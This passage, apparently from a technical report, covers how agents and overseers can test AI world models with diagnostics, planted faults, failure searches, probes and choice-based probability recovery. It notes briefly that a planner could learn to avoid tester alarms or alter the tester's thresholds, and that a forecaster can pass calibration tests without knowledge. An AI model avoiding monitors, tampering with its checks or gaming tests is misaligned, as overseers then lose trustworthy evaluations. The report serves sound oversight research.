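| Held-out loss compared with the correct program, plus predictive and sampler checks | 88% | 2% |

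Simulation-based calibration did no better than chance because it never uses the real data and checks only that a model is consistent with itself, as Dawid's forecaster is. The gate agent would pass it perfectly, since it updates correctly on independent looks. The 88 percent figure is an upper bound because it requires the correct program, and a tester who already had that wouldn't need the test. The 62 and 78 percent figures are more realistic, and the improvement from 62 to 78 came from comparing each program with a small library of rivals.

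The gate agent's model would pass most of the other checks too. For a record of zeros and ones, all four statistics in the predictive checks depend only on the number of open looks, which the agent fits. Searching for a better model would help only if the library contained a persistent chain. Even if the library contained the correct model, the search might not flag the fault, because the study's threshold allowed an excess loss of up to 0.15 nats per observation, and the gate agent's is 0.082. A fault can therefore stay below a general-purpose threshold even when the agent loses all of its possible reward because of it.

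The researchers then gave the diagnostics to language models and asked them to repair the programs. Pooled over 228 matched attempts on faults that weren't visible in the code, the models fixed 46 percent with the diagnostics, 36 percent with only a warning that the program might be wrong, and 27 percent with the unit-test results. Being told that all checks had passed seems to have discouraged the models from looking further.

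Nine language models also wrote programs from scratch. Between 15 and 47 percent of the programs that ran were misspecified, depending on the model. The more capable models repaired 84 percent of their faulty programs with the diagnostics, compared with 71 percent after a review by another language model and 46 percent with no feedback. But GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the nine, repaired only 18 percent with the diagnostics and 41 percent without feedback, so an agent may be unable to use a correct diagnosis.

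These results may not carry over to large learned world models. Xu and colleagues tested small, classical models. They left out mixture models and Bayesian neural networks because the inference software failed even on correct versions of these models, so they describe the 2 percent false-alarm rate as a lower bound.

### Running the world and the model side by side

The programs in that study described fixed datasets, whereas an agent's model must also predict the results of actions it hasn't taken. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions in three Atari-style games. The agent's world model is a set of explicit rules that predict events, rewards, lost lives and object movement. The test saves the game at some point, runs the same sequence of actions from there in the real game and in the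 model, and compares the results. Some sequences repeat what the agent did, and others change one or more of its actions.

| Game | Rule model, observed play | Rule model, changed actions | Decision trees, observed play | Decision trees, changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Seaquest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| King Kong | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

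The scores measure how accurately each model predicted changes, so a model gets no credit for predicting that things stay the same. Both models did worse when the actions changed, which suggests that accuracy on an agent's own record can overstate how well its model would support new plans.

The same method would solve the problem of the rarely seen gate if the gate were in a simulator. A tester could save the state just after the agent sees that the gate is open and run the next step 50 times, and the gate would be open in about 35 of those runs. Each run would need fresh random numbers, since restoring the old ones would give the same result every time. Outside a simulator, an agent usually can't return the world to an earlier state.

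Shindo and colleagues divide the work between a challenger that looks for weaknesses, an optimiser that proposes changes to the rules, and a verifier that decides whether to accept them. By default, a change must improve at least one of three things, without making any of them much worse: the score, the answers to questions about the game, or the accuracy of predictions. After the researchers sped up hazards or oxygen loss, the agent recovered to 86 to 94 percent of its original score, compared with 53 to 66 percent for a standard learning algorithm. The researchers didn't remove each component in turn, so it isn't clear how much the tests contributed. The agent's fixed vocabulary limits its rules and its questions, so the whole process could miss a fault that involves something outside that vocabulary.

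### Agents that simulate only their first guess

An agent with access to a good world model won't necessarily use it to question itself. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) gave nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families the option of simulating actions before taking them. In four tasks involving games, navigation and robot arms, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

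Average success still fell for six of the nine models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. It rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and didn't change for the smallest Qwen model. The models used the simulator in anywhere from 7 percent of cases to nearly all of them, and forcing them to use it made results worse. Success also tended to be lower when models ran more simulations, though harder cases may have prompted more simulations.

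Qian and colleagues also tested questions about images, using a video generator as the world model. GPT-5 never used the generator, and only the two Llama models used it in more than a tenth of cases. After classifying successes and failures with help from GPT-4o, the researchers concluded that the models typically formed one hypothesis and asked for a simulation of it. If the hypothesis was wrong, the generator could produce a convincing picture of the wrong answer. This is an interpretation, mostly of the image questions, and the researchers didn't measure how often it happened. They also didn't test Claude or Gemini models, and newer models may behave differently.

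They propose simulating several hypotheses and choosing the one that best matches the observations. At the gate, an agent that simulates only its own model concludes that going loses 0.1 and that waiting is correct. If it also simulates a persistent gate, it finds that its own model predicts about 50 switches and the persistent model about 30. Its record contains 30, so it chooses the persistent model.

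### When to run each test

The available time and data determine which self-tests are practical:

| Stage | Suitable tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Holdout checks, closure tests, changed actions from saved states | The simulator may share the model's fault |
| Idle time | New statistics, rival models and error predictors, run on stored data | A wide search produces false leads |
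| Live action | An e-process or CUSUM alarm for a few chosen rivals | It misses faults that no rival represents |

An agent can use idle time to search for faults and live action to confirm them. The gate agent could run 24 proposed statistics on its stored record, find the shortage of switches, and fit a persistent model. It would then start an e-process on new looks only, so the search couldn't bias the result. A live alarm should trigger a simple response prepared in advance, such as a more cautious policy, because the agent may not have time to diagnose the cause.

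The component that runs these tests should be separate from the planner. The planner would never choose test trips to the rarely seen gate, so the tester needs its own allowance of trips, within limits that overseers set. If alarms interrupt the agent's work and lower its reward, training could also teach the planner to avoid situations that set them off. The planner should therefore have no way to change the tester's thresholds or delete its records.

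Direct evidence for this separation is limited. Qian and colleagues recommend separate modules for choosing actions and evaluating results, but haven't tested them. The program-repair study offers some indirect support, since writers did better with measurements from a separate program than with another language model's opinion. Separation also isn't enough if both components share a blind spot, such as the assumption that looks are independent.

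## Tests overseers can run before deployment

Overseers can run every test an agent can run on itself. Unlike the agent, they can also withhold data, supply rival models from outside the agent's hypothesis class, and plant known faults. How much of this they can do depends on what the developer gives them.

| Access | Tests it adds | What overseers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its training records | Predictive checks, residual tests, specification tests | Withhold records and fit outside rivals |
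| A simulator | Planted faults, searches for failures | Create situations the agent would avoid |
| Internal activations | Probes and interventions | See whether the agent holds a piece of information and uses it |
| Behaviour alone | Choices between goals, comparisons of continuations | Infer the probabilities the agent acts on |

### The model and its training records

With this much access, overseers can apply the tests from earlier sections directly. They should withhold part of the record from both the agent and the developer, because a developer who sees the test data can adjust the model to pass, even unintentionally. Physicists guard against this with blind analysis, which Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe as hiding the result of interest until the statistical model is final. They may shift the result by an unknown amount or replace the most sensitive data with synthetic data.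 Overseers could do something similar by fixing their statistics and thresholds in advance and opening the withheld record only when the developer submits a final model.

Overseers also need to count how many times a developer submits a model. If a test has 80 percent power and a developer submits the same faulty model five times, each time against a fresh record, the model will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

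A competing model built by an outside team is valuable because the developer's own alternatives tend to share the developer's assumptions. A team given only the raw observations might, for example, build a model with a longer memory than the developer's. Overseers could then use an e-process to compare that model's predictions with the agent's on held-out data.

### Planting faults

A set of overlapping diagnostics has a false-alarm rate and a power of its own, which are hard to work out from the separate tests. Overseers can measure both by building worlds with known faults:

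1. Build a world that the agent's model can represent exactly.
2. Choose several kinds of structural departure, each with an adjustable size.
3. Generate many worlds of each kind and size, including many with no departure.
4. Let the agent learn and act in each world, using its own policy.
5. Run the whole set of diagnostics on each record, with the thresholds planned for the real one.
6. Report the share of fault-free worlds that the diagnostics reject, and the smallest departure of each kind that they detect in at least 80 percent of worlds.

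Suppose the set for the gate contains two tests, each with a threshold of 0.025. One counts how often successive looks match, and the other counts how often looks two steps apart match. The planted gates copy their state from one, two or three steps earlier with a given probability, and otherwise take the opposite state. With 101 looks, the two tests together would reject in roughly these shares of worlds:

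| Chance of copying | From one step earlier | From two steps earlier | From three steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no fault) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.55 | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 78% | 75% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 96% | 8% |

The overseers would report a false-alarm rate of 4 percent and a smallest detectable persistence of about 0.66 for the first two kinds of gate. At a persistence of 0.65, the agent forgoes about 0.12 per step, so overseers who care about smaller losses need a longer record. With 1,001 looks, the smallest detectable persistence falls to about 0.55. The tests would still miss the gate that copies from three steps earlier, and the overseers know this only because they planted one.

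Testing more fault-free worlds gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 , the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points, but 100 worlds with no false alarms would only rule out rates above about 3 percent. The people who run the diagnostics shouldn't know which worlds contain a fault, or they may look harder at those.

Retraining a large agent in thousands of worlds may take too much compute. Overseers could instead train the agent once and change only the world in which they test it. That can make the diagnostics look more sensitive than they are, because the agent hasn't refitted its parameters. For example, a gate that was independent but open 60 percent of the time would look like a structural fault, although the agent's model could represent it perfectly with different parameters. Refitting only the parts of the model that the change affects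 may be a reasonable compromise.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Overseers can plant faults to test the diagnostics, but they also want to know where this particular agent's model fails. Average error over ordinary runs can hide a few situations in which the predictions are very bad. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such situations. The search uses only natural inputs, meaning starting conditions or opening actions that the environment accepts, so tampered images can't cause the failures it finds.

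In their main experiment, a model called LeWorldModel predicted a task in which a simulated agent pushes a block towards a goal. Each input set the starting positions of the agent and the block and the position of the goal, which gave 12,016 valid combinations. The score of an input was the average of the four largest prediction errors in eight runs, with a penalty if too little happened in the task. Their method, BasinLens, has six steps:

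1. Score three inputs chosen at random.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, which estimates the scores of untested inputs and how uncertain those estimates are, and list the inputs that might score highest.
3. List the valid inputs that differ in a single coordinate from one of the four worst found so far.
4. Score the most promising input on either list, with some preference for inputs unlike those already tested.
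5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Test the worst inputs again with new random seeds, and test their neighbours.

With a budget of 64 inputs, BasinLens found at least one input whose error exceeded a fixed threshold in 54.7 percent of searches. A search with the Gaussian process alone succeeded in 40.6 percent, and random search in 10.9 percent. These percentages measure how often the searches succeeded, not how often the world model fails. The random search result implies that only about one input in 550 exceeded the threshold, so an overseer who tried a few dozen random inputs would probably have found none. BasinLens's advantage over the Gaussian process alone could be due to chance at that threshold (p = 0.061), but it was clearer on average over 16 thresholds.

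The failures extended to nearby inputs. In a separate set of 3,510 inputs, neighbourhoods around the worst inputs had an average error of 1.252, compared with 0.608 around middling ones. The effect was weaker on new seeds, where the selected inputs had only about 11 percent more error than the simulator's default start. In a second task, with two rooms, moving only the agent's starting point raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels.

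BasinLens or a variant of it also did better than the standard searches on two other families of world model, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. On two more families, DIAMOND and IRIS, which predicted Atari games, random search or the Gaussian process did best. Overseers should therefore run a simple search as well as an elaborate one.

A world model may predict badly in one region because it was trained on too little data from there, rather than because of a structural fault. To check, overseers can collect plenty of data from the region, retrain the model and measure the error again. If most of the error remains, a structural fault becomes more likely.

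### Internal activations

Overseers with access to a network's activations can train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact about the world from them. If a probe can recover what the agent last saw at the gate, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not use it. To test whether it does, overseers can replace the activations with those produced by the opposite observation and see whether the forecast changes. In a network that computed the gate agent's forecasts, the forecast would stay near 0.5.

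Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a successful probe can be very misleading. They trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases, which suggests that the networks had learned a map, but two of the three did very badly in tests of behaviour.

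Richens and colleagues also point out that because overseers have to train the probe on labelled examples, it may be unclear whether the agent contains the world model or the probe has supplied part of it. Probes can still find knowledge that isn't evident from an agent's behaviour, such as when the agent has a good model but plans badly.

### World models implicit in sequences

The taxi networks output only the next turn, so nobody can inspect a transition function directly. The simplest behavioural test, checking whether each predicted turn is legal, is weak. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 encodes nothing about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its predictions are still legal in more than 99 percent of positions.

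"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests that are stronger than checking whether each predicted step is legal. They apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For a navigation model, the compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states, and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. It is scored on precision, the share of the differences the model draws that are real, and recall, the share of real differences that it draws.

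| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96 percent of the time. When detours replaced some of a network's turns with other legal turns, the two networks trained on efficient routes rarely recovered. In this case, the new tests predicted a practical failure that the legality test and the probe had missed.

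Eight language models given seating puzzles showed similar incoherence. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the tests would work on any model whose output probabilities are available.

The gate agent makes nearly the same forecast for histories that end in the same state, so it would pass a version of the compression test. But it also does this for histories that end in different states, so it would fail the distinction test.

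Both tests require the overseers to know the true rules. They treat a continuation as allowed by the model if the model gives each step a probability above a chosen threshold, usually 0.01. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work with adversarial sequences, using a method that doesn't depend on such a sensitive threshold.

A model can also perform well on the task it was trained for and still lack the structure needed for a different one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this by studying how a model generalises from a little new data. They call the test an inductive bias probe. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

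1. Propose a description of the world's state, φ(x), for each input x.
2. Give every state a label of 0 or 1 at random, and create a small dataset of inputs with their labels.
3. Fine-tune the model on the dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many random labellings, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

If m(x) is the fine-tuned model's prediction, the two scores are

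R = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ) and D = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

A model that has learned the proposed state should have an R near 1. Its D should be about one half, since two states get different labels only half the time. For the gate, φ(x) would be the last look. The gate agent reduces any history to the number of looks and the number of open ones, so it always makes the same prediction for two histories that have the same counts but end differently, and its D on such pairs is 0.

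In the paper's main experiment, a transformer learned to predict the orbits of simulated planets accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. When fine-tuned to predict forces, it produced laws of gravity that looked nothing like Newton's and differed from one slice of the data to another. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat positions alike if they had the same legal next moves. Across the experiments, models that did better on the probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the state.

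To run this test, overseers must be able to fine-tune the model or give it the dataset as part of its input; observing its behaviour is not enough. A low score is evidence that the model doesn't use the state they proposed, but it doesn't identify what the model uses instead. A low score is also not always a fault, because an agent that only has to predict orbits may not need to represent forces.

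### Recovering transition probabilities from choices

For an agent that pursues goals, overseers can infer the transition function from what it chooses. The method of Richens and colleagues estimates the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′:

1. Choose a number of attempts N, a limit k and a second action b.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with a and then get the transition to s′ at most k times in N attempts, or start with b and then get it more than k times.
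3. Record only its first action, which reveals which of the two it has chosen.
4. Raise k until the agent switches from b to a, and call that value k*.
5. Estimate P as (k* − ½)/N.

The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the best agent switches when k reaches the median, which is close to NP. Overseers don't have to wait for the agent to finish a goal, and a binary search over k takes about six questions when N is 50.

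Suppose the gate agent could take on such goals, and the overseers use them to estimate the chance that the gate stays open after it is seen open. An agent with a correct model of the gate would switch at k = 35, which gives an estimate of 0.69. The gate agent switches at k = 25, which gives 0.49. The overseers can detect the fault from this difference without access to the agent's internals.

The original theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent. If k is 30, the gate agent chooses "at most 30" and succeeds about 8 percent of the time, while the other option would succeed about 92 percent of the time. The theorem is also of little use for finding errors, since a competent agent's choices reveal the true probabilities. But Richens and colleagues also give a version that assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally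 according to its own world model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, and overseers can compare it with data.

The error bound given earlier carries over, with the agent's believed probability in place of the true one. In terms of attempts, the estimate is off by at most

√( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ),

where δ is the agent's maximum shortfall in success rate, as a fraction of the best possible by its own lights. With N = 50, P near 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075, which is well below the gap of 0.2 at the gate. If δ is small and N is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√N plus 1/N.

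The proof assumes full observation, fixed probabilities, and a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also have at least two actions and choose deterministically. Most importantly, it must understand the goals and act on them consistently. A language model that misread a long either-or goal would seem to have strange beliefs about the world.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For the most experienced agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with the shortest goals to 0.031 with the longest. For the least experienced, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because their models were wrong and the algorithm was recovering those errors. The algorithm worked even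 though every agent failed completely at some goals. But all the agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiments don't show how well the algorithm works on agents without one.

### Certifying some transitions and not others

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that every agent in a broad class of imperfect agents does much worse than the best possible agent on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify transitions one at a time.

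Their algorithm offers the agent a choice between getting the transition exactly r times in n attempts and getting it exactly r + 1 times, for each r from 0 to n − 1. Each choice places an upper or lower limit on the probability that a nearly optimal agent could be acting on. If the true probability lies within all the limits, the algorithm certifies the transition. For a failure rate δ below one half, the estimate from the agent's choices then differs from the truth by at most

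1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the gate agent's choices imply that the gate's chance of staying open is between 0.46 and 0.54. The true value, 0.7, is outside that range, so this transition gets no certificate.

In a simulated maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. They then placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, and the agent often got stuck in loops. The result is encouraging, although they chose the positions to make the contrast clear.

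The certificate has two limits. The algorithm needs the true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or logs, so it can't certify anything in a part of the world that the overseers don't understand. Overseers also can't draw conclusions about the model from transitions without a certificate, because poor performance there could come from bad planning as well as a bad model. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent fails at a set of goals, someone can construct a wrong world model under which its behaviour looks competent. Overseers who fit a model to behaviour alone could therefore mistake a failing agent for one that is succeeding in a different world.

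### Situations the tests leave out

Tests before deployment cover only the conditions that overseers created or had on record. The taxi network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99 percent of the time without detours, but only 69 percent of the time when one turn in a hundred was a random detour. Overseers who tested only trips without detours would have missed this drop.

Rare conditions are also easy to miss by chance. If a situation arises once in 1,000 steps on average, a 1,000-step trial has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A search such as BasinLens can find rare failures, but only among the inputs on its list. Shi, Liang and colleagues warn that a valid input isn't necessarily a common one, so overseers can't use their results to estimate how often the model would fail in use. Overseers should therefore record which conditions they tested, limit the agent to those at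 first, and keep a runtime monitor in place for the rest.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A second limit is that, even under the right test conditions, a forecaster can pass calibration tests without learning anything about the world. The gate agent passes the simplest test by always predicting about 0.5, but much harder tests can be passed too. Belot's rule, under which an event happens exactly when its forecast is below one half, defeats any forecaster that doesn't randomise. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing randomly between neighbouring forecasts, such as 0.49 and 0.51, with odds based on its past errors. Whoever controls the outcome must act before seeing which forecast was chosen. In the long run, the forecasts come arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of outcomes.

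Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to a much wider class of tests. Suppose a test has a fixed length, uses only the forecasts and outcomes, and passes a forecaster that knows the true probabilities at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Suppose also that an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster knew the opponent's odds for each outcome, it could announce them and pass at least 95 percent of the time. The minimax theorem for two-player games implies that it can do equally well without knowing the odds, by choosing its forecasts at random in the right way. A forecaster that knows nothing about the true probabilities can therefore pass at least 95 percent of the time on any sequence of outcomes.

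The theorem proves that such a strategy exists, not that an agent could compute it or that training would produce it. It also assumes that the tester must accept every possible truth. Overseers avoid that assumption in a planted world, where they set the probabilities themselves and can check whether the agent's forecast after an open look is close to 0.7.

Overseers can also compare forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that a test can identify which of two forecasters is informed, provided that one of them is. At the gate, a rival that accounts for the persistence would soon outperform a forecaster that stays near 0.5. If neither forecaster accounted for it, overseers would learn nothing from the comparison, which is another reason to look for rivals outside the developer's team.

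Overseers can also test the agent on data it couldn't anticipate, collecting all its forecasts before revealing any outcomes. Foster and Vohra's forecaster couldn't correct its errors under this test, because it needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast. The test is harder to pass without knowledge, but not impossible, because Sandroni's argument still applies to forecasts made in advance.
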